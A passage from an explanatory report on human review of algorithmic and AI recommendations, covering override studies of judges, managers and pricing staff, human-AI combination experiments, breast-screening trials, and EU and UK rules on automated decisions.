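A court could not let only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify that group reliably. The "high-skill" group in these comparisons included every judge whose chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably were worse.

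Judges' override rates also respond to pressures that have little to do with accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. After the vote, the judges returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct rates hardly changed throughout. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change a decision's downsides for the judge, perhaps by reducing the fear of blame.

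### Managers who hire against the test

Employers face the same problem of missing outcomes, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour.

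Staff turnover was a serious problem for these firms, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, but the gain was smaller where managers made more exceptions. At a location with a typical exception rate, workers stayed about 26% longer than before the test. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, the gain was about 9%.

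Hoffman and colleagues also compared the 445 managers with one another. Workers hired by managers who rarely made exceptions stayed about 15% longer than those hired by managers who often did, a difference of about two weeks for a typical worker. The researchers found no sign that the frequent overriders were choosing people who left sooner but worked faster, although only six firms supplied data on output.

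These comparisons are weaker than the one between judges, because nobody assigned applicants to managers at random. The data also do not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the test.

As a further check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. If the manager had good reasons for the exception, the person hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red ones hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellow applicants stayed about 12% longer than the reds. The difference between greens and yellows was only 4%, which could be due to chance. This check fills in some of the missing outcomes, but only for people the firm eventually hired.

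The hiring managers who overrode most often had the worst results, but the judges showed no such pattern. A company therefore cannot tell whether its most frequent overriders are its best or worst decision-makers without looking at outcomes.

### Merchants and price setters

Companies can avoid the problem of selective labels by deciding at random whether an override takes effect. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha worked with a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* reports that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, and lowered them on mature and declining products. A tool that learns from past sales has less data on newer products, so one would expect a merchant's knowledge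 to be most useful for those.

The online fashion retailer Zalando ran two larger trials. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country, and managers who specialise in a type of clothing can replace it with a bigger one. The managers know about new trends, but they have to choose a single discount for all countries. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, secretly blocked a random selection of the managers' changes. One trial included only changes that Zalando's own forecasts ranked in the worse half, and the other included them all:

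| Effect of blocking overrides | Worse half only | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No clear change |

Some overrides are much better than others, which the average for all overrides doesn't show. In the trial that blocked every override, blocking the half that the forecasts ranked as better reduced profits. The forecasts could therefore identify many of the bad overrides in advance, without anyone having to decide which managers were good.

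Each trial lasted only about two weeks, which is short for fashion. Blocking discounts left a lot of clothes unsold, and Zalando may have had to discount them later. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, but the results are not simply favourable to its software, since blocking all human changes brought no clear benefit.

### Rejecting good advice

Harmful overrides can result from algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust one's own judgement over an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more reliable. It is the opposite of automation bias, but the same person can show both on different cases.

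*What is Human in Judgment?* tried to measure both in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, which was wrong half the time, and could change their answer. Some recommendations supposedly came from an AI and others from a human analyst.

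In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice performance, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the system was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way.

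The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but they can't prove it because the groups differed in other ways. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft during practice, while the public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing.

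The two groups had almost identical reported rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are hard to accept as a measure of aversion. According to the paper, they are shares of the trials in which the AI's advice contradicted a person's first answer, and it reports 516 such trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four-ninths of them, would have had about 524 trials with any AI advice. The advice should have contradicted their first answer in only about half of those. The count for the public is too high in the same way. Many of the supposed rejections therefore seem to have been cases where the person was right, the AI's advice matched their answer, and there was nothing to change.

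A quiz tournament gives clearer evidence on overrides by people with expertise. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, put 23 experienced players into nine teams and gave them AI teammates built on models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards.

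Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both AIs' answers, but more than half of these overrides must have been right. At least one AI had the right answer on 77.6% of questions, and the teams' final accuracy was 4.1 percentage points higher. So on at least 4.1% of all questions, the teams were right when both AIs were wrong, which means they had overridden both.

The teams did better than the judges partly because the organisers had commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, and the players could discuss each one. Their worst errors came when an AI shared their mistake. If one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

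In another part of the game, the AIs could answer without permission and lose points for the team, but players could silence them. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But about 73% of the decisions to silence an AI came after the best moment, by which time the AI might already have lost the team points.

### When the software breaks

People may be better at noticing that software has gone badly wrong than at improving on it when it works. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova were able to test this in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and nobody told the staff.

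In a 2020 paper, the researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, so a faulty score could look out of place. The study shows that people can partly compensate for a fault they do not know about, but it does not prove that each override was right, because even a correctly calculated score is only an estimate of risk.

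Staff on the same hotline also made investigation rates for Black and white children more equal. In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the rates differed by 9 percentage points when staff chose which cases to investigate, and would have differed by 20 points if staff had followed the algorithm alone.

US immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although the tool now made that recommendation far more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. The officers may have taken the change as an instruction from above, whereas the hotline staff had no reason to think anyone wanted the wrong scores.

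### Limits on override

Lenders have long restricted overrides. A lender that uses credit scores approves applicants above a cut-off and refuses those below it. A loan officer who approves someone below the cut-off makes a low-side override, and one who refuses someone above it makes a high-side override. Lenders commonly limit the share of low-side overrides and require officers to give a written reason for each one.

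US bank supervisors see overrides as evidence about the model as well as the loan officer. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turn out. According to the guidance, it is often a sign that the model needs revision if the override rate is high or if overrides consistently improve on the model's results.

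A bank can track the results of low-side overrides, because the customer either repays the loan or does not, but a high-side override produces no loan to track. A bank that reviews only the results it can see will therefore learn when its officers are too generous but not when they are too cautious. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse, though some of those loans would go bad.

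A written reason for an override helps a bank see whether the officer had information the model lacked. The score may not reflect a better-paid job the applicant started last week, but it probably already includes past missed payments. Writing reasons takes time, though, and busy officers may let a wrong recommendation stand to avoid the paperwork.

If a bank instead limits the number of overrides, letting officers approve only ten of every 200 applicants below the cut-off, they have to choose the ten they are most confident about. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Alex Frankel showing that capping a manager's exceptions is the best policy under some conditions. The cap is most harmful when the model fails. If a data fault gave 60 of those 200 applicants scores that were far too low, the officers would use up their ten overrides and have to refuse at least 50 good customers.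 A bank can reduce this danger by investigating the model whenever officers reach the limit, and letting them continue with a supervisor's approval in the meantime.

Zalando's results suggest blocking only the overrides that are forecast to do badly. This more selective approach has a similar weakness, because the forecast is based on the same company data as the algorithm's price. If the data are wrong, the filter may block overrides that would have fixed the problem.

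Automated pricing can fail badly. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook priced at $23 million and a fault that put thousands of products on sale for £0.01, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. Suppose routine overrides cost a retailer 6% of its profit each year, while a pricing failure would cost it a whole year's profit unless someone stepped in. If people always caught the failure in time, allowing overrides would be worthwhile if failures happened more often than about once every 17 years. If people caught only half of them, the threshold would be about once every eight years.

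The retailer could let any employee halt a price that is far outside the normal range, since anyone can see that a television should not cost a penny. Few people can reliably tell whether a discount of 20% or 30% will earn more, so the retailer could restrict small adjustments to products where merchants have a record of improving on the software, such as those in the growth stage. Staff would still need to practise halting prices, because the quiz teams were slow to silence a failing AI even when they were losing points.

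## Should the machine advise the reviewer or decide alone?

An organisation can let software decide, let a person decide, or have the software advise the person. In experiments, people advised by software have usually made less accurate decisions than the better of the two would have made alone. Dividing the cases has worked better, with the software deciding those where its confidence is high and people deciding the rest.

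### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the spread of individual results, a measure called Hedges' g. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain. But they did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

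In more than 95% of these human-AI combinations, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI working alone by 0.46 when people were better at the task, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

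| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. This is plausible, though the experiments did not test it directly. Someone who spots fake reviews only slightly better than chance has little basis for overruling software that is right 73% of the time.

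The comparison somewhat understates the value of the combinations, because an organisation may not know in advance whether its people or its software will do better, and in a small experiment the higher of two scores is often partly luck. Still, the pattern has held with newer AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by 0.35. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

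Part of the problem may be that participants rarely find out when the advice was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and found that most gave people little opportunity to learn. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that told participants the right answers. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants also got this feedback, and with worse results when they did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

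### Choosing what to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) uses measurements of how people respond to advice to work out which cases to automate. The method applies to questions with two possible answers. The software gives a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is "yes", and V(x) is the proportion of cases people get right after seeing that probability.

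If the software decided alone, it would pick the likelier answer and be right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At an x of 0.9 or 0.1, for example, it would be right 90% of the time. To get the most right answers, an organisation should automate a case when

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

People who used the software's advice perfectly would never do worse than the software, because they would depart from its answer only for a good reason. In this method, automation therefore improves accuracy only where people use advice badly. Automation can also save time, which the formula leaves out.

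V(x) also indicates how much the software should show people about the cases they handle. In the experiment described below, people were right on 73% of statements when they saw a probability of 0.24 and on 79% when they saw 0.81, which averages 76% with equal numbers of each. If they had seen only the average probability, about 0.53, for every statement, they would have been right on about 63%. Showing exact probabilities is better whenever V(x) curves upwards like this.

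The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the software words its advice or which mix of cases is behind the number. This lets Agarwal and colleagues predict the results of arrangements they have not tried.

### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 Americans made 45,030 judgements about whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI advice came from GPT-4o, now an old model, which had no internet access.

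People advised by GPT-4o were right on 73.5% of statements, and GPT-4o alone on 73.3%, but each did better on different statements. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5, it could do no better than guess, while people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than they would have by following it. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when it gave 0.5.

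Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, then tested them on new participants in September 2024. In the table, "traffic light" means people saw one of only three probabilities, for "likely false", "uncertain" or "likely true". The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as zero.

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
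|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Automate confident cases, give no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything, with exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, with traffic light | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything, without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

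The predictions were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. People without advice did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also easier for people. That violates the method's assumption, but the effect was too small to change which arrangement was best.

Advice helped when people had to decide every case. But once the software decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest added only 0.2 points of accuracy, which could be chance. A probability between 0.33 and 0.69 gives people very little information. People's own judgement was still useful, since the best arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than letting GPT-4o decide everything.

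A cleverer way of combining the answers would not have helped much either. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to both the people's answers and GPT-4o's probabilities, and it reached 75.3%.

People followed the software too little mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Participants saw the right answer after every statement, so feedback alone did not solve the problem. In an earlier study, by contrast, Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. Training that corrects one group's mistake may therefore not help another group.

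### What a better model leaves for people

Since V(x) describes people, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate the effect of a newer model without rerunning the experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. If people saw its probabilities and made every decision, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. The best mixture of machine and human decisions would reach 86.7% and send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% when the model was GPT-4o.

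Out of 1,000 statements, people would therefore judge 139 and add about three right answers. The 2024 participants spent about 44 seconds on each statement they handled, so at that pace each extra right answer would take roughly half an hour of work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be, as it does for alerts.

The estimate assumes that people would respond to GPT-5.6 Sol's probabilities as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's. The answer key is also unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol's answer differed from the key, and found that for 12 of them the key was wrong or the right answer was unclear, so the model's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

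### Evidence without a verdict

Evidence can help people more than a probability near 50% when a case is doubtful. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to users. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, and specially trained raters supplied the correct answers. The researchers built a fact-checking model from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It searched the web and answered each question up to 50 times, and its confidence was the proportion of answers that agreed.

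The model was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of several raters. Giving people those 280 sentences and leaving the rest to the model raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

That is a net gain of about 30 right answers. Each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings, and raters usually completed 25 ratings an hour, so the rating took about 60 hours, or two hours for each extra right answer.

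Jain and colleagues then tried nine kinds of assistance on the low-confidence sentences, with separate groups of about 72 raters. Three of the groups show the main pattern:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% |
| The same, plus the model's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% |

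(The 45% is a calculation from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%.)

The quotations helped when the model's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The model can reach a wrong verdict from good evidence, and a rater who sees only the evidence can still reach the right one.

Three displays caused clear over-reliance: the evidence with the model's reasoning and verdicts, the same display with a confidence score added, and the overall verdict with only a confidence score. The verdict alone also seemed to mislead raters, but that result could be due to chance. Two opposing arguments caused no over-reliance but didn't help when the model was right. Offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the display with reasoning and verdicts.

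When the researchers combined the model's confident answers with the majority votes of raters who saw the quotations, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain much of this improvement, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. Individual raters with quotations were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences in that run, while practised raters with no assistance were right on 74.1% in a later one. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the results, so the mixed system may be slightly less accurate on new sentences.

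By that later run, unassisted raters' accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the raters' growing skill. A beginner benefits from evidence that a practised rater would find anyway, and a verdict that is right 60.5% of the time is a poor guide for a rater who is right 74% of the time. Dividing the work between the model and unassisted practised raters still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3%.

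### Trusting the software too little and too much

The participants in the fact-checking experiment would have done better by following the AI more often, while some of DeepMind's raters made errors they would have avoided without its advice. Both problems occurred among the advised analysts in Bono's phishing trial. They would have classified more emails correctly by accepting every verdict, so on average they followed the software too little. But when the software wrongly marked an attack as harmless, they missed it far more often than analysts who never saw the verdicts.

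The finding that people reject good advice from software and the finding that they accept its bad advice come from different comparisons. The first compares people with a rule of always following the software, which mainly measures how much good advice they reject. The second looks only at cases where the software is wrong and compares people who had its advice with people who didn't. When software is usually right, rejecting a small share of its good advice can cause more errors than accepting most of its bad advice.

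Telling reviewers to trust the software more would lead them to reject less of its good advice but accept more of its bad advice. Dividing the cases can reduce both errors. The software decides the cases where it is confident, so reviewers can't reject good advice on those, and reviewers decide the rest, where they can work without seeing a verdict that might mislead them. This depends on the software's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, because no reviewer will be there to correct it when it is confident and wrong.

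### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can also mislead people when it repeats what they already know. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and a piece of software each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag by itself means the patient has about a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance is about 83%. But if the software used the same test result as the doctor, the second flag adds nothing and the chance is still about 6.5%. Treating the two flags as independent in that case is called correlation neglect.

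Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled the effect of this mistake on someone estimating an unknown quantity. In slightly simplified notation, let p be the information available to everyone at the start, h the person's own information and a the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The average squared errors are:

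- person alone: 1 / (p + h)
- AI alone: 1 / (p + a)
- person with advice: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = p + h + a

The first term for the person with advice is the error they would make if the two sources really were independent. The second is the penalty for overlap. With p and h both set to 1, and an overlap of two-thirds, the formulas give:

| AI's information (a) | Person alone | Person with advice | AI alone |
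|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.500 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.456 | 0.417 |

The weak AI makes the person's decisions slightly worse, because its few new facts don't make up for the double counting. An AI with as much information as the person helps, and the two together do better than either alone. The strongest AI helps the person even more, but it does better alone than the two do together.

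In this model, the person always decides better with advice than alone when the overlap is below one half. When the overlap is high enough (above three-quarters in the example), the person with advice is never the best choice, and the organisation should let either the person or the machine decide alone, whichever has more information.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people never learn to allow for the overlap. But an AI might run out of accessible information first. Software that can read an email but cannot telephone the sender cannot get all the information an analyst could. Amin and colleagues also assume in their model that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are, which the fact-checking experiment suggests they don't.

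Correlation neglect probably wasn't the main problem in that experiment, because people's unaided answers were only weakly correlated with GPT-4o's. It could matter more in phishing triage if the analyst and the software read the same email. Advice based on something the analyst hasn't seen, such as sign-in records, would overlap less with the analyst's own judgment. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap directly.

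### Letting people choose where to trust the model

People can decide in advance which kinds of case to leave to the software, instead of relying on its confidence. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach on online comments. Moderators on sites such as Reddit already write rules that report every comment containing a certain word. In conditional delegation, the rule reports a comment only if it contains the word and the model also classifies it as toxic. A moderator can therefore choose a word as ordinary as "you" and let the model separate insults from polite replies.

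The researchers asked 240 online workers to write at least ten rules each. Most could search a large set of comments and see how the model classified them, but not the correct answers. The others wrote ordinary keyword rules without the model. Half worked on Wikipedia comments like those in the model's training data, and half on Reddit comments, which it had not been trained on.

On both sites, the delegation rules had higher precision than the model alone, meaning that a larger share of the reported comments were toxic. They also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, because the model was much less accurate there and some slurs were such reliable signs of a toxic comment that the model's predictions added little.

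A confidence threshold would not have solved the problem on Reddit. Even when the model reported only comments it scored as at least 93% likely to be toxic, its precision was just 58%. Its scores did not separate correct classifications from incorrect ones well, but people could identify words for which its classifications were more reliable.

Workers wrote rules faster when shown the words the model relied on most. On Reddit, however, this lowered precision, probably because workers adopted some of the words without checking how well they worked. This resembles automation bias in decisions about single comments, but a bad rule affects every comment it covers.

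Lai and colleagues measured mainly precision, which suits volunteer moderators who cannot deal with every toxic comment. A security team would also need to know how many attacks its rules let through. For example, the university analysts knew that students often make their computers reachable from the internet, so they could let software close alerts about this when they come from students' own devices. But the software would also close these alerts if an attacker had taken over a student's laptop, so the team would still need to check a random sample of the closed alerts.

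### Two large tests in breast screening

Breast screening provides a test, on real patients, of dividing work between radiologists and software. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, so software can replace one of the two readings without leaving any case entirely to a machine.

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload in 2025, and Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the missed cancers in January 2026:

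| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In the trial, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those without it. Researchers usually measure what screening missed by counting the cancers that appear between screenings, although some of these grew too recently for anyone to have seen them. The AI group had 12% fewer such cancers, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that AI support was not much worse by this measure, but does not prove that it was better.

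Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the rest would probably have been found at the next round. Some might never have harmed the patient, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Later rounds should help show how many there were of each.

In MASAI, the software both decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram and advised them on what to look for, so the trial can't separate the effects of these two roles. It does provide some reassurance about automation bias. Radiologists in Dratsch's experiment often followed wrong suggestions, and a lone reader who sees a low risk score might be tempted to look less carefully. If this had happened often in MASAI, more cancers should have appeared between screenings, but the trial found no such increase.

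The German study PRAIM, which Nora Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025, covered about 460,000 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use AI support. The software labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal". If a radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist reached a judgement before seeing the alert, as in the cognitive forcing designs.

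With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and slightly fewer women were recalled for further tests. Radiologists accepted only about a quarter of the alerts, but those they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The second radiologist might have found some of these cancers without the software.

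PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the adjustment may not have removed every difference between the groups. Its 2025 results also did not include cancers found between screenings, so they can't show whether AI support reduced the number of missed cancers.

PRAIM does, however, give an idea of what would happen if software decided the easiest cases alone. The software labelled roughly 148,000 mammograms normal, about 57% of those in the AI group. Radiologists read them anyway and found 20 cancers. Leaving those mammograms to the software would have saved nearly 300,000 readings, about 15,000 for every cancer missed. The radiologists had usually seen the "normal" label, which might have made them less careful, so they may have missed other cancers.

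## What does the law ask of the human reviewer?

The law can stop an organisation from letting software decide alone, even when the software would make fewer mistakes. Some rules require only that a person can intervene, while others require a person to consider each case. None of the rules below specifies what share of errors the reviewer must catch.

Most of these legal requirements apply only to decisions that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan, a job or a benefit. A company that lets software close phishing reports or approve a coding agent's commands can normally choose its own arrangement for human review. In Utah, the state's agreements with individual companies set the review stages for automated prescribing.

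### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

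An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. SCHUFA told OQ her score but refused to reveal how it weighted the underlying information, and argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

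The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the score "plays a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. Otherwise the agency would escape Article 22, and OQ could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not owe her one and the bank would not know how the score worked. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

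The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU's ruling rests on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case, which found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU set no percentage. Its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that it left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

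The court examined how much weight the score carried and made no finding about how bank employees checked it. The judgment is nevertheless sometimes read as a ruling on careless staff. For example, Barot (2024), in *Believing or doubting*, an article for the French data protection regulator's research lab, says the court found the employees' intervention not meaningful. The court also stressed the gap in protection that arises when one company produces the score and another uses it, so it is less certain how far its reasoning extends to a company that uses its own software's recommendations.

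Barot also argues that a system in which an algorithm chooses which cases people review does not meet EU requirements unless it includes several layers of human intervention. This is too broad, because Article 22 does not normally cover alert queues. But a lender that divided loan applications by confidence threshold would need one of the three exceptions for every application the software decided alone, however accurate the software was.

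The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22's restrictions on automated decisions. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal for abandoning a prohibition with limited exceptions, and later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. In October 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still described Article 22 as restricting these decisions and linked it to an €825 million fine on Uber.

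### Automation bias in the AI Act

In the European Commission's current text, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider is usually the company that develops the system, and the systems that the Act classes as high-risk include many that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

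Article 14 mainly concerns what the system enables a reviewer to do. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, and its customer could still give reviewers only four seconds per case. Article 26 covers part of this gap by requiring the customer (the "deployer" in the Act) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

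Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also discuss how hard it would be to enforce a duty of awareness. Experiments give their concern some support, since even physicians trained to evaluate AI output did much worse when its advice was wrong. Awareness also does little to help a reviewer who has no time to check the output, and only the employer can change the workload.

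The Act adds a requirement for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before acting on a match, the deployer must have at least two competent people verify it separately. If each missed 46% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would miss about 21%. The benefit would be smaller if both mistook the same resemblance for a match. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

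None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them just in time, entering into force on 27 July. The current dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
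| AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Software that reads mammograms would normally fall into the second group. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring system for years without having to meet Article 14.

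### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the new provisions, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

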